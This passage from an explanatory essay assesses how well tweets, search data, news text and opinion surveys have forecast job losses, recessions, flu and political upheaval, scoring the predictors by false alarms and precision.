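The series jumps about from the start, so the collapse after 2011 that had puzzled the team looks like one more jump rather than the gradual decay of a good signal.

They then changed small details of the method. Suppose that 100 of Monday's 500 tweets are positive and 50 are negative, and that 200 of Tuesday's 500 are positive and 100 are negative. The ratio of positive to negative tweets is 2 on both days. Subtracting negative from positive tweets and dividing by the total gives 0.10 on Monday and 0.20 on Tuesday. Both formulas are sensible measures of mood, and nobody could say in advance which was right. With the second formula, the correlation for 2008–2009 fell from 0.65 to 0.00.

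Tweets containing the word "jobs" can also be about Steve Jobs, the television show *Dirty Jobs* or sex. Conrad and colleagues wrote a program to sort the tweets, expecting the relevant ones to match the survey better. The correlation with the survey was only 0.17 for tweets about news and politics and −0.23 for tweets about people's own work, but 0.71 for job advertisements and 0.42 for irrelevant tweets. Job advertisements might have good reason to follow the economy, but their correlation dropped to −0.24 with the other formula. The team concluded that there was no evidence the original relationship had been more than chance. This conclusion is more credible because it also applies to some of their own earlier work.

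### Counting lost jobs

The most careful project of the period was the University of Michigan's Social Media Job Loss Index. Antenucci and colleagues used a sample of 19.3 billion tweets, roughly 10% of all those posted from July 2011 to early November 2013, to estimate how many Americans file a first claim for unemployment insurance each week. The government publishes this figure weekly, so they could check the index often.

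The researchers first let a computer pick the phrases whose frequency best matched unemployment, but none of the 100 best matches had any plausible connection with it. They then chose phrases by judgement, such as "lost my job", "laid off" and "unemployment", and dropped the ones that turned out to mean something else. "Sacked" was far too common to be mostly about work, and the phrases around "lost work" were mainly about computer crashes. Tweets about unemployment also rose by about a third in the weeks when the official jobs report came out. The researchers removed that effect because people tweeting about the report would only be repeating the official figures.

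About 2.4 million tweets remained. The economists combined ten groups of phrases into one series, weighting the groups by how they moved together, and used the series to estimate claims for the same week. From July 2012 they tested this in real time, refitting the model each week.

The series explained 59% of the variation in claims. Claims were generally falling over those two years, as was the talk of lost jobs, so part of that match is two downward trends. A stricter test used the consensus of professional forecasters, who publish a forecast just before each release. The index explained 15 to 20% of the variation in their errors. Trends can't account for this, because the errors have none to speak of. The index also had the sense to ignore a sharp drop in claims in September 2013, which came from a computer upgrade in California that delayed the paperwork. (It wasn't immune to nonsense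 of its own. Tweets about a "pink slip" jumped in December 2012, probably because of an advertising campaign for boots with the footballer Tom Brady.)

Michigan put the index online and updated it weekly, so anyone could see whether it kept working. The paper came out in March 2014. According to Conrad and colleagues, the index began to diverge from actual claims in the middle of that year and never regained its earlier accuracy. Weekly refitting didn't prevent this, perhaps because each refit used all the data back to 2011, so the model would have adjusted only slowly to a change in how people tweeted.

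### Google Flu Trends

The best-documented failure involved influenza estimates, which can be checked against official figures every week. Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and it did so before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figures. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

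Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's estimates.

Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons for the errors in Google Flu Trends. First, Google had searched through 50 million terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 flu readings. With so many candidates, some matched flu only because they were also popular in winter, such as searches about high-school basketball, which Google's developers had to weed out. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. When it began to suggest related searches to people who had typed in a symptom, flu searches could rise without any increase in flu. Lazer and colleagues thought that Google could have avoided most of the error by combining its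 search data with the latest CDC figures and regularly recalibrating the model. They titled their check of the following season "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick". In a reply to other researchers, they also insisted that such problems are not inherent in all big data.

Flu is easier to track with search data than a recession because it comes every year and errors show up within weeks. An economic index built from searches might run for six years or more before anybody learned whether it could detect a downturn, and the search engine it relied on would have changed many times by then.

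Twitter changed even faster than Google. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon* (2010) reports that Twitter's traffic grew 50-fold during the two years that O'Connor and colleagues studied. Most people tweeting about jobs at the end of 2009 can't have been on Twitter at the beginning of 2008, so a change in the tone of tweets may have come from new users rather than a change in mood. The Michigan survey avoids this problem by drawing a fresh national sample each month. Researchers also had no control over their access to tweets. Conrad and colleagues got theirs from a service called Topsy, which Apple bought in 2013 and shut down in 2015.

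The data also covered short periods. Bollen's data came entirely from the 2007–09 recession, so they couldn't show what Twitter looks like before one. Preis and colleagues' data covered only one recession, the same one, and the job-loss index was fitted to 28 months of recovery. These signals therefore had no track record, good or bad, as recession warnings, whatever their value on ordinary days.

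### New attempts since 2023

The newest work on job loss addresses some of these faults. *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* (Lee, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, JoblessBERT, trained to recognise people who disclose that they are out of work, including those who use slang and misspellings such as "needa job" that a list of phrases would miss. The study used posts by 31.5 million American Twitter users from 2020 to 2022 and, according to Science 2.0's *Social media is a faster source for unemployment data than government*, adjusted for the difference between Twitter's users and the population. ScienceBlog's *Social Media Posts Predict Unemployment Spikes Two Weeks Early* reports that the posts predicted unemployment claims up to two weeks ahead of the official data.

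This improves on the 2014 index because the model processes whole posts and the adjustment addresses the problem of who is posting. The main doubt is about the period studied, since claims rose from about 200,000 a week to more than six million in the spring of 2020, a change that would be hard for any indicator to miss. A forecast of claims two weeks ahead is also a nowcast with a small lead rather than a recession warning.

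Investors have had less success with measures of sentiment. CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* compared three funds that trade on such measures with the US stock market. An equal mix of the three returned 1.0% a year, against 10.7% for the market, and at its worst lost 51% of its value, against 25% for the market. The funds are young and use different measures, so the comparison is weak evidence about any one method, but it suggests that no one has yet sold the public a reliable way to profit from sentiment.

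Twitter has also changed since these studies. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in 2023 he ended free access to its data and renamed the platform X. Lee and colleagues' data stop in 2022, so the obvious next step is to test their model on later posts.

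## Predicting political upheaval from news and surveys, from 2010

In December 2010 a street vendor in Tunisia set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. The protests that followed drove out the president within a month and spread to Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011 after almost thirty years in power. The rulers of Libya and Yemen also lost power, and civil war broke out in Syria. Most political scientists, economists and governments had not expected the uprisings. The region's autocracies had looked stable for decades, and the economies of Tunisia and Egypt were growing.

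Researchers then went back to news archives and opinion polls and reported that these had contained warnings. Upheavals should be better than recessions for testing such claims, because there are far more of them worldwide. But a warning sign in Egypt means little until someone has checked how often the same sign appeared in countries that had no upheaval.

### News tone and life ratings before the Arab uprisings

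Leetaru (2011), in *Culturomics 2.0*, reported that the tone of world news had forecast the revolutions in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, and the stability of Saudi Arabia. The method, described in Scientific American's *News Mining Might Have Predicted Arab Spring*, resembles the word lists that economists use, applied to newspapers, broadcasts and online sources from more than 130 countries. The long-run average tone is set at zero.

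In early 2011, the tone of news about Egypt fell to a low that it had reached only once before in three decades. The protests in Cairo began on 25 January, so much of the bad news was probably about the uprising itself. The earlier low is a bigger problem for using tone as a warning, because Egypt had no revolution in the thirty years before 2011. Tone therefore gave one false alarm and one correct signal, which may have come too late to help anybody.

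Leetaru's paper came out seven months after Mubarak fell. *'Culturomics 2.0' forecasts human behavior by supercomputing global news* (2011), a press text, rightly describes the prediction as retroactive. It adds that the method placed Osama bin Laden within 200 kilometres of Abbottabad, where American forces had killed him four months before publication. To test the method, somebody would have to set the level of tone that counts as an alarm and then score every country in the archive.

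The polling evidence is better. Gallup asks people in many countries to rate their lives now and in five years' time, and sorts them into "thriving", "struggling" and "suffering". It published figures for Egypt and Tunisia in early February 2011, on the ninth day of the Egyptian protests. HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose* reported that the share of Egyptians who were thriving fell from 29% in 2005 to 11% in 2010, a figure Gallup later corrected to 12%. According to National Review, the Tunisian share fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010, while GDP per person rose by about a third in both countries over five years.

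The 17-point fall is too large to be due to chance, given a margin of error of 2.6 points. *Richer And Worse Off?* (Appel, 2011) quotes a Gallup text reporting a decline in every Egyptian income group since 2005, with an upturn since 2009 only among the richest fifth. Gallup also points out that Tunisia rose from 40th to 32nd in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking even as Tunisians were rating their lives noticeably worse. Here people's answers contained information that the output figures did not.

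The right time for a warning is harder to determine. Egypt's biggest drop came between 2007 and 2008, about three years before the revolution, so a warning issued then would have counted as a false alarm if the forecast covered only two years.

Gallup also put Egypt and Tunisia on a par with Libya, Yemen, Iraq, Morocco and the Palestinian Territories. Four of the seven lost their rulers in the uprisings. Morocco's king kept his throne after offering a new constitution, and the leaders of Iraq and the Palestinian Territories also stayed in power. Four out of seven would be excellent precision for any indicator in this field, but Gallup made the comparison after the Tunisian president had fled. All seven places are in one region, and the four revolutions were one wave, in which each success encouraged the next uprising. Bahrain and Syria also had uprisings but weren't on the list.

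Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina (2020), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Peaceful Uprisings*, studied 119 countries from 2007 to 2014, including countries that had no uprisings. They found that dissatisfaction with life made peaceful uprisings more likely, even after accounting for the objective measures that researchers usually consider, but had no such effect on violent uprisings. So the link isn't limited to Egypt and Tunisia, and it makes some sense that unhappy people would protest more readily than they would take up arms. But the researchers were explaining uprisings that had already happened, and the Arab uprisings fell in the middle of the period they studied. They also estimated an effect on the likelihood of an uprising, which isn't enough to work out how many false alarms a forecaster should expect.

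### Four facts about a country

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of American academics funded by the CIA, did count the false alarms, but its model used no news or opinion data. The group had been looking for conditions that precede upheaval. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, lists 141 episodes of instability from 1955 to 2003. It includes civil wars, genocides, state collapses and sudden turns away from democracy, and merges events in the same country that were less than five years apart. Only two or three countries became unstable in a typical year, and episodes began in 1.9% of all country-years.

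With events that rare, they borrowed a method from medicine. For each country that became unstable, they picked three from the same region that stayed stable, and compared all four two years before the event. If an African country broke down in 1969, they compared its 1967 figures with those of three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971. They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

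- regime type, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy;
- infant mortality, relative to the world average;
- whether four or more neighbouring countries had armed conflicts;
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

Regime type mattered most. The riskiest category was a partial democracy with factionalism, where elections are competitive but polarised blocs treat them as winner-takes-all. Thailand before its 2006 coup is one example. The odds of instability in such a country were about 37 times those in a full autocracy, though the margin of error runs from 13 to 101.

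Recession, inflation and public debt added nothing once these four variables were in the model. This suggests that a good recession indicator may not also warn of revolutions.

In the matched samples the model looked superb. Of the country-years with the highest tenth of risk scores, 87% were followed by instability. But a quarter of the cases in those samples were onsets by construction, against fewer than one in fifty in the world at large. Goldstone and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they ranked every eligible country each year from 1995 to 2004 using a model fitted only to earlier data. If a place in the top fifth counts as a warning, the result was:

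| | Instability two years later | No instability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 | 995 |

Recall was 86% and the false-alarm rate was 19%. Precision was only 7%, but still four times the base rate. Of the roughly 125 country-years in the top tenth, 14 (about 11%) were followed by instability. The same model scored 87% in the matched samples, and only the base rate differs.

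The test was also only partly out of sample. Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the weights each year from past data, but they had chosen the four variables using data from the whole period to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. Of the four onsets they added later, the model had put three in the top fifth, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, checked how well the model performed afterwards. Its accuracy varied widely over time, peaked in the decade that the original study had used as its test, and was relatively poor in the most recent years. They found that the Arab uprisings alone didn't explain the decline, even though these broke out in autocracies, which the model treats as fairly safe. They also found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict.

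They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. That may well be right, but selection could also account for part of the decline, since a search through dozens of variables will favour those that happen to fit the years studied. Either way, a model can pass a ten-year test on 21 onsets of instability, which is more than the number of US recessions since 1945, and still perform worse in the following decade.

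### How news articles become a forecast of conflict

Regime type and infant mortality change slowly, so they can help predict where upheaval is likely but are of little use for predicting when. News changes every day, and the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh have spent years trying to use it to predict when upheaval will occur.

Their first method looked only at changes within each country. If military affairs fill 15% of the news about one country every year, while in another their share rises from 3% to 6%, comparing levels makes the first country look more dangerous. Comparing each country with its own average picks out the second, where coverage has changed. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2018), a set of slides for a talk, explains that a forecaster who uses only changes can be sure of predicting timing, but throws away the useful fact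 that some countries are more dangerous than others.

Mueller and Rauh later kept both kinds of information in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021), which describes a system that forecasts the start of conflict every month for each of about 190 countries. They define a start as a month with at least one death from armed conflict or terrorism after a month with none. They leave out the later months of a continuing conflict, because it takes no skill to predict that a war will still be going on next month. Their data contain 2,112 onsets in about 56,000 country-months, a base rate of 3.8%.

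The text came from more than four million articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *The Economist*, LatinNews and BBC Monitor, a service that translates foreign media. An article counts towards a country if its headline or opening paragraph names the country or its capital. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, reduces each country's monthly news to the shares of 30 topics, such as terror, trade, religion and industry. Mueller and Rauh add the number of words written and a running total for each topic, in which each earlier month counts for 80% as much as the one after it. They refit the topic model every month on the articles published by then, so that later events don't affect the topics.

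Three more numbers record the country's history of violence as the months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths and since the last month with at least 500.

A random forest combines all this by averaging the forecasts of 400 decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to split the country-months into riskier and safer groups. In one simplified tree, the first question is whether the running total for international relations is below 0.099. The risk of an onset is 4.1% where it is and 1.9% where it isn't. After up to eight such questions, the tree's forecast is the share of past cases in the final group that led to an onset.

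Mueller and Rauh tested the system by training it on data up to January 2005, forecasting February 2005, and repeating this with each new month until August 2020. The test has a small flaw because final monthly death counts come out much later than newspapers do, so a forecaster at the time would have had rougher figures for recent violence.

Newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terror in the month before violence broke out in a long-peaceful country as in ordinary months, and less about the economy, trade, transport and international relations. Mueller and Rauh (2019), an earlier version of the same paper that used quarters instead of months, found the same shift within individual countries. Over the two years before armed conflict, the share of military news rose and the share of economic news fell. A forecaster who counted only alarming words would miss the decline in economic news.

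### The easy problem and the hard one

Countries that have just stopped fighting often start again, a pattern Mueller and Rauh call the conflict trap. The risk of a new onset is close to 40% in the month after a conflict ends, and almost 90% of all onsets come within two years of the last one. After ten years of peace, the risk is about 0.2% a month. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting conflict in countries with such long periods of peace the hard problem. They argue that it is the one that matters for prevention, because a country with a three-month-old ceasefire is already known to be in danger.

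They scored three versions of the model by AUC:

| | All countries | At peace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| History of violence only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all countries, four million news articles did not improve a forecast based on three numbers about past violence. In long-peaceful countries, past violence predicted no better than guessing, and all of the forecast's accuracy came from the news. The forecast for those countries scored 0.79, with a wide margin of error (0.71 to 0.86) that is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is the best evidence so far that news text gives early warning of a rare event.

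There are far fewer than 2,112 hard cases. In the 2018 slides, which count only outbreaks with at least 50 deaths in a quarter, 75 of 433 onsets since 1989 were in countries with no such conflict in the previous ten years. That is still far more than recession forecasters have, and the cases are spread over many countries and almost three decades.

A model with an AUC of 0.79 still gives many false alarms where onsets are rare. Suppose that at some threshold it catches half of the onsets and gives false alarms in 10% of months without an onset, which is consistent with that AUC. In a country just out of a war, with a base rate of 40%, 77% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 1% in a country at peace for ten years, with a base rate of 0.2%.

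Forecasting is easier over a longer window, because more happens in a year than in a month. For forecasts a year ahead, the 2019 version had a precision of roughly 10–20% on the hard cases at moderate levels of recall, or four to nine false alarms for each hit. Its precision across all countries was 50–60%. The area under the precision-recall curve for the hard cases was only 0.08, compared with 0.01 for a model that used the history of violence alone.

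Whether that is good enough depends on what a government would do with the warning. If one warning in ten is right and an intervention prevents half of the conflicts it targets, it takes about twenty interventions to prevent one conflict. Twenty quiet diplomatic missions would be cheap compared with a civil war, but twenty peacekeeping forces probably wouldn't be. Mueller and Rauh use the same trade-off in their own calculation, where less effective interventions call for a higher threshold.

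They also compared news with variables modelled on those of Goldstone and colleagues. In forecasts of any violence in countries that had long been at peace, the standard variables plus conflict history reached an AUC of 0.66, while news plus conflict history reached 0.81. For conflicts with at least 50 deaths, the scores were 0.75 and 0.80, a difference well within the margin of error. News is therefore clearly better for forecasting small outbreaks, but may be only a little better for the larger ones that people worry about most. Adding the prices of 60 commodities, which feature heavily in research on the causes of war, didn't consistently improve the news forecast, and neither did adding GDP or its growth.

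Mueller and Rauh's risk estimate for Tunisia entered a relatively high period after 2010, so their system seems to have reacted to the uprising more than it anticipated it. They note that their estimates respond to violence generally, with a sharp jump in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. The 2019 version couldn't be tested on Syria, the deadliest outcome of the Arab uprisings, because the data on deaths didn't cover the country.

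### Turchin's forecast for 2020

All of these scores are for events that had already happened. By contrast, Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical societies, wrote in a letter to *Nature* in February 2010 that the next ten years were likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe.

Peter Turchin based his 2010 forecast of political instability in the United States on four trends that had all turned for the worse in the 1970s. Real wages had stagnated or fallen, the gap between rich and poor had grown, universities were producing more people with advanced degrees than the economy could employ, and public debt was soaring. He also noted that unrest had broken out about every fifty years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which made another outbreak due around 2020. He didn't think it inevitable, and suggested more progressive taxes and fewer surplus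 graduates as ways to avoid it.

Turchin later set out the model in detail. It multiplies measures of ordinary people's hardship, competition within the elite and the weakness of the state. Pressure therefore builds quickly when all three rise together, and more than triples if each rises by half. Opinion polls are used in the measure of state weakness, which combines public debt with the share of people who distrust the government.

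In a 2020 assessment in the journal *PLOS ONE*, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev, a Russian historian and sociologist, used yearly counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots from an international archive. They found that both had risen sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several large countries of western Europe. The killing of George Floyd in May 2020 set off some of the largest protests in American history, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol.

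Turchin's forecast named a place, a period and a direction, and it was right, which puts it ahead of nearly everything else in the field. But it gave no threshold for "growing instability" and no probability, so any clear increase would have counted as success. A coin toss between more unrest and less would have had an even chance of being right. Turchin also helped to assess his own forecast, as van Baardwijk and Franses did with their forecast of ankle-length skirts. The archive's counts come from newspaper reports, so they can rise when reporters pay more attention.

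The European countries add little evidence. They all went through the same financial crisis and austerity, and protests multiplied in the same years in places as different as Chile and Hong Kong, so a forecast of more unrest would have succeeded almost anywhere. No one can tell how much of the American unrest of 2020 came from the trends in Turchin's model and how much from the pandemic, which the model didn't include. The fifty-year cycle rests on three peaks, with none around 1820, and the next chance to test it comes in about 2070.

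### Forecasts published every month

Monthly forecasts for many countries give results much sooner. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, has published forecasts every month since 2018. Mueller and Rauh made theirs public in 2021 at conflictforecast.org. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, describes monthly updates for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 smaller areas. The series starts in January 2010, so its first eleven years of forecasts were reconstructed afterward.

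The scores that Mueller and Rauh published for their system also date from before the launch. For forecasts a year ahead, the 2021 paper gives an AUC of 0.96 for all countries and 0.73 for the hard cases. Moving from one-month to one-year forecasts raised the first figure and lowered the second, so a high overall score is very weak evidence of skill on the hard cases. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), a thesis that builds an open-source forecasting system, still reports AUCs for every model on data from ViEWS, Conflict Forecast and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, and then makes predictions about the real future. Any such table is more useful if it includes precision and a separate line for countries without recent violence.

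The largest wars since 2021 have been poor tests of the hard problem, which is predicting conflict in countries without recent violence. Ukraine, Sudan and Israel had all seen deadly fighting within the previous ten years, so they were easy cases by Mueller and Rauh's definition. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may not even count as an onset, because people were still dying in the conflict that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. A government would have wanted a warning that this small war was about to become a huge one, so it matters that ViEWS now forecasts the number of deaths as well as the chance of conflict.

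These systems largely leave out the events most like the Arab uprisings. Crowds of mostly unarmed protesters brought down governments in Sri Lanka in 2022, Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025. A model of deaths in armed conflict isn't designed to predict such events, and if Witte and colleagues are right, people's ratings of their own lives are better predictors. Those ratings exist for most countries, so a researcher could set a threshold now, publish the list of countries below it, and count the uprisings and false alarms over the next few years.

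## The recession warnings of 2021 to 2026

In autumn 2021, *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting US Downturns* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2021) said that the United States was entering a recession. David Blanchflower, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, and Alex Bryson of University College London based the warning on household surveys. They had found that consumers' expectations fell by at least ten points before every US recession since the 1980s, and expectations had just fallen by more than that. Employment and wages were still growing, but Blanchflower and Bryson thought the surveys were the better guide.

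They deserve credit for publishing a rule and a forecast before anyone knew the outcome, but no recession followed. Over the next four years most of the well-known indicators, hard and soft, gave the same false warning at least once. By early December 2026 the NBER had dated no US recession since the two-month one of 2020.

### The ten-point rule

Blanchflower and Bryson call their theory "the economics of walking about". It is a version of the local-knowledge explanation of sentiment.

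They used Michigan's expectations index and the Conference Board's, which is based on whether people expect business conditions, jobs and family income to be better, worse or the same in six months. For each question, the Conference Board divides the positive answers by the total of positive and negative answers, ignoring everyone who expects no change. In March 2021, 39% of people expected better business conditions and 11% expected worse, a ratio of 0.78. A year later the shares were 19% and 24%, a ratio of 0.44. More than half of the people in the second survey expected no change, so a fairly small group can move this index a long way.

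In 2022 Blanchflower and Bryson, in *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment in the USA*, reported that the two indexes had predicted "six of the last six recessions", 6 to 18 months ahead. Their own monthly figures give a weaker result. The table shows how far each index had fallen from its earlier high by the month the NBER identifies as the economy's peak, with the 2022 figures for comparison.

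| Peak of the economy | Fall in Conference Board index | Fall in Michigan index |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 26.3 | 17.6 |
| July 1981 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| July 1990 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| March 2001 | 36.0 | 24.7 |
| December 2007 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| February 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| No peak (early 2022) | 35.3 | 24.1 |

Four of the six recessions clearly fit the rule. Neither index had fallen ten points by the 1981 peak, and in 2020 both were at their highs in the peak month. Blanchflower and Bryson count a 21.3-point fall in the Conference Board index for the 2020 recession, but it happened between February and March 2020, as the pandemic shut the country down.

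If any ten-point fall counts as a warning, there was also a warning before the 1981 recession, because the Conference Board index fell by 24.5 points between November 1980 and February 1981 before recovering most of the loss. That makes five recessions out of six. But false alarms then have to be counted by the same standard, which Blanchflower and Bryson didn't do. Michigan's expectations index also fell by more than 20 points from 2002 to 2003, in the summer of 2005 around Hurricane Katrina, and during 2011, and no recession began within 18 months of any of these falls. Adding the falls of 2021–22 and the winter of 2024–25 makes at least five false alarms against five correct warnings, and smaller falls would add more false alarms. The rule's precision is therefore at most 50%.

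A third survey measure did a little better. Michigan asks people whether they expect more unemployment in a year's time. Before each of the first five recessions, the share answering "more" had risen 11 to 27 points from its low by the peak month. Before the pandemic it had risen only two points. But it also rose from 14% in July 2021 to 26% that October, another false alarm.

### A forecast of 5.8% unemployment

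Blanchflower and Bryson also turned the indexes into a number that anyone could check. They fitted this equation to monthly data from 1978 to early 2022:

unemployment in a year = 7.04 + 0.476 × unemployment now − 0.0127 × Conference Board index − 0.0337 × Michigan index

In February 2022, unemployment was 3.8%, the Conference Board index was 80.8 and the Michigan index was 59.4. The equation gives an unemployment rate of 5.8% for February 2023, but the actual rate was 3.6%.

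Low expectations account for only part of that error. If both indexes had still been at their 2021 highs, the equation would have forecast 4.6% unemployment, because it moves any low unemployment rate towards the historical average. That effect produced about 0.8 points of the forecast rise, and the fall in expectations added the other 1.2.

The equation had already failed once by then. Using figures for February 2021, it predicted 6.4% unemployment for February 2022, but the actual rate was 3.8%. Blanchflower and Bryson attributed such errors to the pandemic, which had pushed unemployment up to almost 15% before it fell unusually fast. They emphasised that the equation did well before the recessions of 2001 and 2007, predicting 5.4% when the actual rate was 5.7%, and 6.2% when it was 6.8%. But they had fitted the equation to data that included both recessions.

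NBER's *Can Consumers' Expectations Predict Downturns?* (2024) describes similar findings for Europe from a study of 29 countries, where fear of unemployment rose everywhere in the first half of 2008. Fear also rose between 2018 and 2019 in 17 of 28 countries. The researchers take this as a sign that Europe might have gone into recession even without the pandemic, though 17 of 28 is not much better than chance. Fear rose sharply again in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, but unemployment in the euro area was lower a year later.

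### What the conventional indicators did

Like the surveys, the standard recession indicators gave false alarms. The yield curve inverted in 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. Figures published in summer 2022 showed that output had fallen in the first two quarters of the year, which met the newspaper definition of a recession, but a revision in 2024 changed the second quarter to a small rise. In October 2022 a model from Bloomberg's economists put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%.

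The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index, which combines ten series, did especially badly. It fell every month from the spring of 2022 until early 2024, and the Conference Board forecast a recession for much of that time before withdrawing the signal in February 2024. Two of the ten series are the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates (the yield curve) and a measure of consumer expectations, so the index's false alarm partly repeated those of the yield curve and consumer sentiment.

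The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, uses only the unemployment rate. It signals a recession when the three-month average is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Blanchflower and Bryson's dates show that, using the data available at the time, the rule signalled all six recessions since 1980 two to four months after the economy's peak. This is late for a forecast but well before the NBER's announcements. In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3% and the three-month average was 0.53 points above its low, just enough to trigger the rule. Sahm herself doubted the signal. Unemployment was rising largely because more people were looking for work, partly through immigration, and there had been no wave of layoffs.

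Blanchflower and Bryson had a similar rule, that a one-month rise of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate indicates a recession. The rate as first published rose by that much in May 2023, from 3.4% to 3.7%.

The surveys were still wrong, but these failures make it harder to argue that soft data were uniquely misleading. Rapid interest-rate rises and high inflation had often come before recessions, and the indicators that depended on this pattern failed together when no recession followed. Because the failures shared a cause, the whole period is close to a single test. Jobs, spending and income, which the NBER considers when dating recessions, mostly kept growing, and a forecaster who simply watched them would have been right.

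### The Beige Book index

The Cleveland Fed's Beige Book index is a warning system built from the opinions of businesses. The Beige Book has a chapter for each of the 12 Federal Reserve districts and a national summary. Cleveland Fed economists used FinBERT, a language model trained partly on financial text, to classify every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The index is the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the sum of the two. A chapter with 40 positive and 60 negative sentences scores −0.2, however many neutral ones it has.

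Of the five ways tried of using the scores, the plain average of the 12 districts did best and the national summary alone did worst. Estimating a separate weight for each district did slightly worse than weighting them equally, probably because there were so few recessions to estimate the weights from.

The plain average's AUC of 0.96, reported in the first section, was a fair measure of its performance before the pandemic. At a threshold of 26%, its false alarms all came within a few months of a recession, just before the one in 2001 or just after the one that ended in 2009.

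The index's estimated probability of recession crossed the threshold in November 2022, in October and November 2023, and in April 2025. The economists regard all three episodes as false alarms. The April 2025 alarm has an obvious cause. President Trump had announced a large package of tariffs on 2 April, the Beige Book that month mentioned them often, and sentiment fell sharply in all 12 districts. The two earlier alarms had no such trigger. In October 2025 the index's estimate of the chance that a recession was under way was 24%, just below the threshold.

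The AUC of 0.96 already includes these three alarms, but a few bad readings among the more than 300 Beige Books since 1985 barely affect it. For someone deciding in 2025 whether to believe the next warning, the three most recent alarms matter far more than the average since 1985.

The economists related the index to output growth, unemployment, inflation, interest rates and uncertainty about policy to find out what had changed. Before 2021, sentiment tended to be better when growth was stronger and worse when inflation was higher. After 2021, neither had a statistically significant link with the index, while the estimated effect of the Federal Reserve's interest rate was five times as large as before. From June 2022 to October 2025 the index averaged −0.2. Business people, who see orders and payrolls every day, were nearly as out of step with the statistics as consumers were, so the mismatch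 is hard to explain by anything peculiar to household surveys.

### Hard and soft data in a real-time test

The most thorough comparison of hard and soft data is from the San Francisco Fed. For every month from August 1999, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues estimated the probability of a recession within the next six months. One model used more than 130 hard data series on output, jobs, housing, prices and financial markets. The other used only nine soft series. Six were answers from the Michigan survey, and the other three measured policy uncertainty, the tone of economic news and the tone of the Beige Book.

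To test the models in real time, they rebuilt both for each month using only the data that existed then. They condensed each group of series into a few common factors and used shrinkage, setting its strength to the value that had worked best in recent years whose outcomes were already known. A recession followed within six months in 43 of the 316 months for which the outcome is known.

The researchers counted a probability of at least 25% as a warning, and repeated the exercise at 50%.

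| Threshold | Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Soft data | 23 | 20 | 64 | 53% | 26% |
| 25% | Hard data | 17 | 26 | 17 | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | Soft data | 21 | 22 | 25 | 49% | 46% |
| 50% | Hard data | 6 | 37 | 8 | 14% | 43% |

At a 25% probability threshold, the soft-data model caught more of the pre-recession months than the hard-data model but gave almost four times as many false alarms, which fits sentiment's reputation for being jumpy. At 50%, the soft model caught only two fewer of these months than it did at 25% and gave 39 fewer false alarms, and its precision was higher than the hard model's. The hard model rarely gave a probability above 50%, even when a recession was close. Which kind of data looks more reliable therefore depends on the threshold.

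Which model is better again depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, neither model beats a forecaster who never warns and so makes 43 mistakes. If a miss is three times as bad, the weighted error total is 91 for the soft model at 50%, 95 for the hard model at 25% and 129 for never warning. The nine soft series therefore did about as well as more than 130 hard ones, but neither set did well enough to rely on alone.

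### Does mood add anything to the hard data?

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues also fitted a combined model. They measured each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing would score about 0.14 at six months.

| Data in the model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Soft only | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
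| Both | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Both, without the Michigan answers | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

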